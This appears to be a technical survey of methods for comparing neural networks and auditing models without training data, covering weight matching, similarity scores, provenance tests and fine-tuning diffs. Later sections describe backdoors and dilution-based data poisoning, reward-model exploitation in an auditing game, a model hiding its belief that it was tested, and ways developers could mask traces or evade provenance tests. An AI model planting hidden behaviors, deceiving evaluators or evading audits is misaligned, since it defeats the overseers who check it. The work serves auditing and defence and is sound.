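De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons in one layer of an image network whose outputs had a cosine similarity of 1 on the inputs they examined, while their weights had a cosine similarity of −0.02. This helps with restoring a shuffled copy, because neurons that behave alike can still be told apart by their weights. But it makes separately trained networks harder to compare by their weights, since two neurons with the same function could easily have unrelated weights.

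Each incoming weight connects a neuron to a particular neuron in the previous layer, so comparing these weights across networks makes sense only if the previous layer's neurons also have counterparts in the other network. A poor match in one layer therefore makes the next layer harder to match.

Researchers often judge a pairing by averaging the two networks' weights after reordering one of them. They measure the error barrier, which is the largest excess error along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

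max over α of [E(αA + (1 − α)B) − αE(A) − (1 − α)E(B)]

where E is the error rate and α runs from 0 to 1. For two VGG-16 image networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, Sharma and colleagues found a barrier of about 70% before reordering and 3–8% afterwards. The pairing they computed at the end of training also worked at every earlier stage.

Their pruning experiment gave further evidence that the pairing is meaningful. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights from one network and retrained it to find the connections it needed to reach full accuracy. They then kept only the matching connections in a second, separately trained network, reset its weights to their values from early in training, and retrained it. When they reordered the second network's neurons to match the first's, it reached full accuracy with only about 7% of its weights. Without reordering, it fell short no matter how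 many weights they removed.

This shows that weight matching finds more than chance resemblances, but not that each neuron has a true counterpart. Brown and colleagues found that wide networks tolerate averaging even when their neurons match poorly. And if the neurons really corresponded, reordering networks A and B to fit a third network, C, should also make A and B fit each other. Sharma and colleagues found that the barrier between A and B was much higher this way than after matching them directly, although it shrank as the networks got wider. They point out that the approximate algorithm may partly explain the higher barrier.

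The same study compared weight matching with activation matching, which minimizes the distance between the two networks' activations on the training data. The two methods did about equally well on wide, fully trained networks. Weight matching failed on networks trained for fewer than about 80 passes through the data and on heavily pruned networks, although good pairings existed in both cases. Weight matching depends mainly on large weights, which develop later in training. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, but deleting weights at random made the matching worse. Activation matching was more reliable overall, but it can't be used without suitable inputs.

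Language models have another obstacle because their MLP neurons read from the residual stream, and two separately trained models can use completely different coordinates for it. Reordering the neurons cannot correct for this difference.

### DOCS and the repeated layers in Yi

Layers within a single language model share the same residual stream, so their weights can be compared directly. Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, introduced a score for this, whose name stands for distribution of cosine similarity. For each neuron j in one layer, the method finds the most similar weight vector in the other:

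sⱼ = maxₖ |cos(xⱼ, yₖ)|

Here xⱼ and yₖ are the weight vectors of neuron j in the first layer and neuron k in the second. The method then fits a Gumbel distribution to all the sⱼ and records where the curve peaks. This distribution is a standard model for the largest values in random samples. The method repeats the process starting from the second layer and averages the two peak positions.

CKA can be applied to weight matrices too, but it fails badly when they are orthogonal, meaning that their columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For any two n × n orthogonal matrices X and Y, ‖YᵀX‖² is n, while ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √n. If the calculation skips the usual step of subtracting averages, then

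CKA = n / (√n · √n) = 1

however different X and Y are. DOCS can tell them apart. For two neurons and a copy rotated by 45 degrees, every cosine similarity is 0.71 in absolute value, and so is the DOCS score. Min and Wang found that some of the weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are nearly orthogonal. Many of its CKA scores between weight matrices lay between 0.78 and 0.80, so they revealed little about which layers were alike.

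In most of the models Min and Wang examined, neighboring layers had the most similar weights. Unusually, in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the weights feeding the MLP neurons were very similar between layers 9 and 25, 10 and 26, 11 and 27, and so on. Min and Wang suspect that the developers repeated a block of layers to save on training costs.

Using CKA on activations didn't make this repetition plain, so someone relying on activations alone would probably have missed it. When the researchers ran several sentences through the model and compared the same layers' outputs, the scores were fairly uniform. They attribute this to residual connections, which pass much of the same information to every layer, so the outputs can look alike whether or not the weights do.

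DOCS gives one score for a pair of layers, but the calculation also finds each neuron's best match in the other layer. A researcher could keep these matches, although several neurons may share the same one.

DOCS wouldn't work on separately trained language models without changes, because their residual streams use unrelated coordinates, which lowers the cosine similarities to roughly chance. In layers the size of Llama 3.1 8B's, with 14,336 neurons that each have 4,096 incoming weights, a neuron's best match by chance would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. A DOCS score that low would not show that the two models compute different things.

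### Predicting similarity scores with PARIS

A researcher can train a separate network to predict from the weights how similar the activations would be, instead of comparing the weights directly. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) does this with a method called PARIS (Parameter-based Analysis for Relational Inference of Sites). A site is a place in a network where someone could record activations, such as the output of a block of layers.

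The researchers run a fixed set of probe inputs through a collection of trained networks and compute similarity scores for pairs of sites in the usual way. They then train a predictor to estimate these scores from only the two sites' architecture and weights. Once trained, the predictor estimates scores for new networks without running any inputs through them.

PARIS represents each site as a graph in which nodes stand for neurons and operations, edges carry the weights, and a label marks the site. The graph includes only the computation leading up to the site, since later weights can't affect its activations. It goes back further than the nearest layer because two layers with identical weights produce different activations if they receive different inputs.

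The predictor processes the graph in rounds. Each node has a list of numbers, hᵢ, and sends a message to every node it feeds:

mᵢⱼ = Whᵢ ⊙ ψ(aᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ describes the edge, including the network's weight, and W and ψ are learned parts of the predictor. Each receiving node updates its list using the sum and average of its incoming messages.

Neither sums nor averages depend on order, so shuffling a layer's neurons has no effect on the prediction. Attention blocks need separate treatment. They contain pairs of matrices, such as the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K, that affect the result only through their product. Replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, changes both matrices but not the product:

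(W_Q M)(W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

PARIS therefore puts the product, rather than the separate matrices, in the graph. PARIS has no such guarantee for rescaling. If one layer doubles a value and a later layer halves it before it reaches the site, the true score stays the same, but the predicted score may change. In tests on ResNets, Lin and colleagues found that such rescaling made relatively little difference.

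The method has two variants. PARIS-Ind turns each site into a list of numbers, z, independently of the others. It then estimates the dissimilarity of two sites u and v as

1 − exp(−ε‖H(z_u − z_v)‖)

where the predictor learns a separate matrix H for each similarity measure, and ε is a positive number that sets the scale. The lists can be stored and reused, which saves a lot of work in large collections. PARIS-Joint processes both graphs together, so that details of one site can affect how it reads the other. This makes it more accurate at predicting scores, but it has to repeat the work for every pair.

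Lin and colleagues tested both variants on ResNets and vision transformers of various widths and depths, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They kept the test networks separate from those used to train the predictor. The targets were five similarity measures: two are versions of CKA, one counts shared nearest neighbors, and two compare what linear models can predict from each layer.

They compared PARIS with eight other methods of predicting the scores from architecture or weights, judging each by how accurately it ranked the pairs of sites. Among the methods that process each site independently, PARIS-Ind ranked the pairs best in three of the four combinations of architecture and dataset, with large gains on vision transformers. PARIS-Joint did better than PARIS-Ind.

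PARIS-Ind predicted CKA between 27 sites in a ResNet-56 and nine in a ResNet-20, producing 243 scores while processing only 36 sites. Early sites matched early ones and late sites matched late ones, and several neighboring sites in the ResNet-56 typically shared a counterpart in the ResNet-20. Earlier studies that measured CKA directly had found the same broad pattern.

A more practical test was to search a collection of networks for the layer most similar to a given one. The researchers took the predictor's top five candidates and measured how far the best of them fell short of the most similar layer in the whole collection. If that layer had a dissimilarity of 0.10 and the best candidate had 0.13, the shortfall would be 0.03. PARIS-Ind had the smallest average shortfall among the methods that process sites independently, and PARIS-Joint improved on it.

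The last test joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. From 20 possible connections, each method chose five to try. The connections PARIS chose lost the least accuracy and came close to the result of trying all 20, although PARIS had never been trained on joined networks. PARIS-Ind did best on CIFAR-10 and PARIS-Joint on CIFAR-100, so better predictions of similarity scores don't always lead to better choices of which layers to connect.

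PARIS requires initial work, including training the predictor and processing every graph. After that, comparing a pair is about 37 times faster than measuring the scores directly and uses about one-eleventh of the peak memory. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the method for repeated comparisons or when data is scarce, but not for a single comparison.

PARIS doesn't identify matching neurons. CKA ignores rotations, so a predictor trained to reproduce it doesn't need to preserve the differences that distinguish one neuron from another. A similar predictor could perhaps learn to match neurons, but it would need training examples of neurons that really correspond.

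PARIS still depends on data, but at an earlier stage, when its predictor is trained. The predictor learns from scores on one set of probe inputs, so it estimates what the score would be on inputs of that kind. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 scores wouldn't estimate how similar two networks are on chest X-rays. In the main experiments, the test networks also had the same general architecture and task as the networks in the training collection. To compare two large language models this way, an auditor would need many similar models, and suitable text to run through them, to train the predictor.

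### Language models that read weights

Language models can sometimes work out what a small network does by reading its weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, all 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a video game. Without any tools, it named the game as Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, tabulates the experiments and criticizes how the researchers presented them. Astra named the right game for all four game-playing networks and the right shape for all three networks of about 24,000 weights that generate shapes. It also passed all three tests on a 7.2-million-weight transformer, identifying its language and the parts that copy earlier text. But it analyzed the transformer's weights by writing Python programs instead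 of reading them directly, and Honnibal objects that the post's summary blurs this difference. The difference matters less for comparing networks without data, because Astra didn't run the transformer in that experiment either.

The main objection to the game result is that the task was easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one cell of a small grid, and that the inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code can map which cells have large weights in the first layer. In Breakout, the weights for the player form a horizontal line along the bottom of the screen, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks a person could recognize at least three of the four games from such maps.

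The layer sizes support this. The grid has 10 × 10 cells and five kinds of object, which gives 500 inputs to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to labeled inputs. Most weights in large language models have no comparable labels. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) also notes that some results rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems the researchers designed, although they released complete logs of every experiment.

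These experiments identify what a network was trained to do, but don't match its neurons with another network's. They suggest a useful approach, though. When two networks have the same labeled inputs, an auditor can compare their first-layer neurons by their weights on those inputs, without any data.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

A language model's vocabulary provides labels of a similar kind. Multiplying the right weight matrices together shows how strongly one token directly promotes another as the next token, whatever coordinates the residual stream uses. Researchers call the result a virtual weight. They could use virtual weights to compare two models with the same vocabulary, even if the models were trained separately, but many virtual weights have no useful function.

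*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) shows that weights can mislead when read without data. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read only the weights might conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions".

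Such weights arise because training can't set every connection between tokens independently. The direct connections between about 16.8 million possible pairs of tokens all pass through a residual stream with only 256 coordinates, and the two matrices involved contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Strengthening a useful connection therefore also changes others. The researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

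To find these weights, they measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions in either direction. For a weight that acts directly on the output, they estimate effectiveness as

½ × the average over inputs of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each possible next token's score, and the variance is calculated using the model's own probabilities p. Suppose a weight adds 3 to the score of a single token. The formula gives 0.95 for an input where that token has a probability of 0.3, but only 0.00045 where its probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model reliably rule out the token it promotes. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights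 from "IN".

A feature's largest weights were sometimes informative. The researchers found a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights promoted pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages promoted Arabic script.

Weights can also mislead because they can cancel each other out. One feature responded mainly to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. A second path, through the attention block, contributed almost exactly the opposite amount for each position, so position had little effect overall. The direct weight from the line-break token was small and easy to miss. The feature depended mostly on earlier code, through attention, and strong negative weights kept it from responding to other kinds of blank space.

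Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Removing the smallest 70% raised it far more. But the researchers couldn't tell which connections mattered from the weights alone, and needed about 537 million tokens of training text to measure effectiveness.

This model is tiny, and the methods don't scale easily to large ones, but there are signs of the same problem in larger models. Anthropic researchers had already found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they connect were never active together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and say they had studied models one prompt at a time mainly to avoid them.

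Two networks can differ in their weights without differing in behavior. They could share every useful connection and still have different interference weights because they arrange the same information differently. A large weight that appears in only one of them is a reason to look further, preferably with inputs that activate both ends of the connection.

An auditor should also hesitate to dismiss weights that seem to do nothing, because the measurements in Transformer Circuits Thread cover only the text the researchers used.

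## What an auditor without the training data can find out

How much an auditor can learn depends largely on whether the two models share an origin. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's neuron order and residual-stream coordinates, so the auditor can compare the two models number by number, often using whatever text is available. Separately trained models don't share a neuron order or residual-stream coordinates.

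### What further training changed

An auditor who has the weights of both versions can see how each neuron changed. A change in its incoming weights changes which inputs activate it, and a change in its outgoing weights changes what it adds to the residual stream.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in test models with deliberately trained behaviors. Some models had backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad example, and others had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They found neurons behind these behaviors and built auditing methods that detect the behaviors from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this is generally true, descriptions of a base model's neurons should stay useful after fine-tuning.

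They also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget a subject, in this case hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so an auditor who only asked test questions could easily conclude it was gone.

Activations can also reveal what fine-tuning changed, even on text that has nothing to do with the change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a base model and a fine-tuned one. They recorded the residual stream halfway through each model and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

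δⱼ = average over texts of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

Here h is the vector of activations at token j. The subtraction makes sense only because the two models share the same coordinates.

They interpreted δ by inserting it into a prompt to see which tokens it promoted, and by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generated text. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, the promoted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the multiple of δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output included "a cozy cat coffee".

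They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been for, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Found the broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) | Found many details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
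| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

An auditor may not have the version of the model from just before the fine-tuning in question. For models with planted false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison used the original pretrained model instead, so the chat training in between didn't hide the trace of the fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to what all the fine-tuning examples have in common. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

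If the explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the trace much fainter. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models also learned the false facts less well, although the drop was small for two of the three. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that a model has no trained-in behavior, because developers usually train on varied data, and a developer with something to hide could add more.

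### Whether one model descends from another

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) develop statistical tests for whether two models are related by descent. They call two models independent if their training began from separately drawn random weights. The tests give a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models are independent.

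The simplest test measures the distance between two models' weights, then shuffles one model's neurons 99 times and measures the distance again each time. If the original order gives the smallest of the 100 distances, the p-value is 0.01. A much smaller p-value would take many more shuffles this way.

A faster test pairs the neurons one to one by cosine similarity and looks at their positions. If neuron i in one model has partner π(i) in the other, and each layer has h neurons, the rank correlation between the positions is

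r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

If every neuron's partner is in the same position, r is 1, and for independent models it should be close to 0. With 14,336 neurons per layer, as in Llama 3.1 8B, chance typically moves r by about 0.008, so an r of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a shared origin. Neurons can be shuffled separately in each layer, so the layers provide independent evidence and the researchers can combine their p-values.

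The test depends on where the matching neurons are, not how well they match. Two independent models may both develop a neuron for commas, but chance determines its position in each. The p-values are therefore exact whatever data the models were trained on, provided that training treats all neurons alike in at least one of them. A developer can be sure that its own model meets this condition, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's account of their model.

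The auditor can pair the neurons by their weights, which requires no inputs, or by their activations. To get activations, Zhu and colleagues used sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. These sequences are enough to recognize the same neuron in a related model, though they would be a poor guide to what the neuron does.

The study covered 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Both versions of the faster test detected all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

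Comparing the models' outputs didn't work. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, yet its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did.

Shuffling a model's neurons can hide its origin from these tests. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses the two sums, g and u, inside each gated neuron, which a shuffle has to move together. The test pairs the two models' neurons by their g values on some text, pairs them again by their u values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Agreement suggests a shared origin, even if the neurons have been shuffled.

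The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread out as p-values should be. The researchers also tried to disguise Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama 2, by replacing one MLP layer at a time with a new layer twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the old one. The test still linked all 32 replaced layers to Llama 2.

I am less sure about separate training runs on the same data. The researchers trained two copies of OLMo 7B from different random weights and tested them at four points. The second test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.03, after 18 billion tokens. Four independent tests would produce a value that low about one time in ten, so this may be chance. But separately trained models develop some matching neurons, which could make the two pairings agree. Also, 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama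 2 was trained on, so the test needs checking on fully trained copies.

The second test can also trace parts of a model. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced each MLP layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192. Zhu and colleagues identified which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. They then matched the neurons in the first layer and found that the remaining neurons came from throughout the original layer. Individual neurons correspond across the two models because the smaller model inherited its neurons from the larger one.

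An auditor can't use these tests to determine which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. The tests also classify a model as independent if its developer trained it from new random weights on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. A developer accused of copying could therefore pass the tests despite having relied heavily on the other model.

### When the suspect model only returns text

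If a company offers a model only through an interface, an outsider can't examine its neurons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*, instead test whether a suspect model shares a reference model's peculiar responses. They ask the reference model to choose a random letter from a to z, and search for strings of text that make it choose a particular letter. They then add each of 500 such strings to the start of the same request, send it to the suspect model, and count how often it gives the intended letter.

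An unrelated model should give the intended letter about once in 26 tries, or 19 times in 500. The p-value is the chance of doing at least as well as the suspect did:

p = P(X ≥ x), where X follows a binomial distribution with 500 trials and probability 1/26

For example, 30 matches would give a p-value of 0.012. The auditor needs the reference model's weights or output probabilities, but only text from the suspect model. If the interface gives no probabilities, the auditor estimates the most likely answer by querying 100 times per string, for a total of 50,000 queries.

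The method detected every fine-tuned model in the tests, but the strength of the evidence varied widely. The weakest evidence was for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B, which had 29 matches where chance would give 19 (p = 0.02). Using the reference model's gradients instead of its output probabilities to find the strings lowered the p-value for the same model to less than one in a trillion.

Some strings, such as one that simply asks for the letter c, work on almost any model and can therefore produce false matches. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues favor strings that work on the reference model but fail on a third, unrelated one. When strings made for Qwen2.5 3B were tested on the unrelated Mistral 7B, the p-value for a link between the two models was about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ without this control and 0.29 with it. A tiny p-value is therefore reliable evidence of a link only if the test makes the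 right assumption about how unrelated models behave.

In *Witness Overlap*, a September 2026 study of the direction of descent, a different test that also uses only outputs missed 14 of 160 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

An auditor who checks many possible sources will find some false matches by chance. With a 5% threshold, 20 unrelated candidates would produce one false match on average. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by building a set of likely sources that contains all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. Its experiments used models with up to 3 billion parameters.

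Providers can also interfere with these tests. *Stemma* (2026), another test for suspect models that return only text, allows for ordinary changes in how a provider deploys a model, but assumes that the provider doesn't detect the test queries or alter the answers. The strings that Chen and colleagues use look like gibberish, so a provider could probably filter them out.

### The dispute over Solar Open

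A dispute in South Korea shows how easily a similarity score can mislead. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, publicly suggested that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, the evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale each coordinate of the residual stream before it enters a block.

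Upstage was one of five teams in a national project to develop Korean models from scratch. Digital Today reported that the project's first evaluation was due to eliminate one of them that month.

A similarity of 96.8% sounds damning, but unrelated models can easily reach it. LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and often stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if their ups and downs have nothing in common:

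| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The cosine similarity of these lists is 4 / 4.16, or 0.96. Their correlation, which first subtracts each list's average, is exactly 0. More generally, if two unrelated lists have the same average μ and standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity is about

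μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This gives 0.968 when σ is about 18% of μ. The reported figure is therefore evidence of copying only if it is higher than the figure for the same parameters in unrelated models.

An analysis called *solar vs glm* makes this kind of comparison. It reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, and about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. It concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't settle whether one model derives from another, and recommends methods that use more of the network. One of them, REEF, compares activations with CKA.

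Upstage held a public verification session in Seoul on January 2 and disclosed the model's training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Digital Today reported that Upstage also acknowledged using open-source code, as the license allowed, to help developers run the model, and that it corrected the attribution. Shared code for running a model isn't evidence that its weights came from somewhere else.

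Only Upstage could provide the training record. Without it, an outsider would have needed a test that compares many of the weights and has known error rates on unrelated models.

### Whether separately trained models share a mechanism

Suppose an auditor knows that model A relies on watermarks and wants to know whether model B, which another company trained separately, does too. Weight matching won't work directly if both are language models, and PARIS predicts similarity only for whole layers. The auditor therefore has to find inputs that reveal the mechanism in both models.

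When the mechanism is known, the auditor can make pairs of inputs that differ only in the relevant feature, such as the same photograph with and without a watermark. If B's output changes, B is sensitive to watermarks. The auditor can then look for neurons in B that distinguish the two versions, remove them and see whether the sensitivity disappears. This doesn't require the training data or a complete matching of the two networks.

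The same output can still come from different mechanisms. A may respond to Chinese characters while B responds to any text in the corner of a picture. The auditor could tell them apart by testing pictures with Latin text or with Chinese characters in the middle. If B doesn't respond to any of these pictures, it may still rely on a kind of watermark the auditor didn't think to include.

Searching for an unknown mechanism is much harder. A tool from Anthropic's Fellows program compares the features of models with entirely different architectures, which its developers call the most challenging case. A single comparison can produce thousands of features that only one model has, and somebody has to work out which matter. The tool is built to find differences, so it should also miss a fault that both models have, because that fault would appear among their shared features.

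In 2024, Anthropic researchers had a similar problem even when they knew a model contained a planted backdoor. A crosscoder found features related to the backdoor but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences. A more sensitive method fine-tuned an existing autoencoder in stages on different combinations of model and data, including data that contained the backdoor behavior. An outside auditor usually wouldn't have that data.

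### What the training data would add

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game is the best-known test of how different kinds of access affect what an auditor can find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to discover this objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

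The training data helped because a team could search it for documents describing the flaws. But the fourth team lacked the weights as well as the data, so the game doesn't show how much the data alone helped.

Later work suggests that an auditor can sometimes manage with the weights alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. AI agents given these descriptions outperformed other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data.

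The researchers also used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but such descriptions can still be false, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Having the training data doesn't guarantee success either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes training examples that had little effect alone but produced a backdoor when mixed with clean ones. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on programming tasks after an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Training on these alone left the rate of misaligned responses at about 7%, similar to the rate for the model before this training. When 20% of the examples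 were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16% under that instruction but didn't change under an ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between the poisoned and clean examples. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always appear together, so nothing there links the bad behavior to the trigger in particular. The clean examples show the task without the trigger or the bad behavior, so the model can learn that the behavior depends on the trigger. An auditor who checked each dataset separately could find both harmless. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so they show that the effect is possible but don't show that it is common.

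### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers had until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. In the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most content, but they don't have to release the data.

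A summary of the training data would help an auditor choose probe inputs. An auditor who knows that a model was trained heavily on medical journals and computer code can collect more text of both kinds. That should be enough to compare layers and to activate many of the neurons that detect ordinary subjects. The summary is unlikely to reveal a planted behavior, because a few hundred poisoned examples would not show up in a summary of trillions of tokens.

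*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether another model or a piece of text derives from that developer's model. Language models tend to remember text from later in training better, so a derived model should show traces of the same order. The paper suggests that developers who don't want to publish all their data could disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence in which their model was trained on Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

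That would help establish where a model came from, but not what else it learned. For each of an auditor's questions, the table lists suitable access and methods, and what could still be true if a method finds nothing.

| Question | Access needed | Usable method | What a negative result fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did further training change? | Weights of both versions, and any ordinary text for activations | Compare neurons by position, or average the activation differences | That training added no hidden behavior, since varied data can mask the trace |
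| Does one model descend from another? | Weights of both | The matching tests of Zhu and colleagues | That the developer didn't distill the other model |
| Does a model that only returns text descend from a known one? | Weights or output probabilities of the known model, and many queries to the other | Random selection probing, with an unrelated model as a control | That the models are unrelated, since fine-tuning or filtering can weaken the signal |
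| Do two separately trained models share a known mechanism? | Weights of both, and inputs that trigger the mechanism | Paired inputs, then removal of the neurons that respond | That the second model lacks the mechanism, since another trigger might activate it |
| Do they share an unknown mechanism? | Weights of both, and varied inputs | Compare learned features, then test suspicious ones | That they have no fault in common, since the inputs may not activate it |
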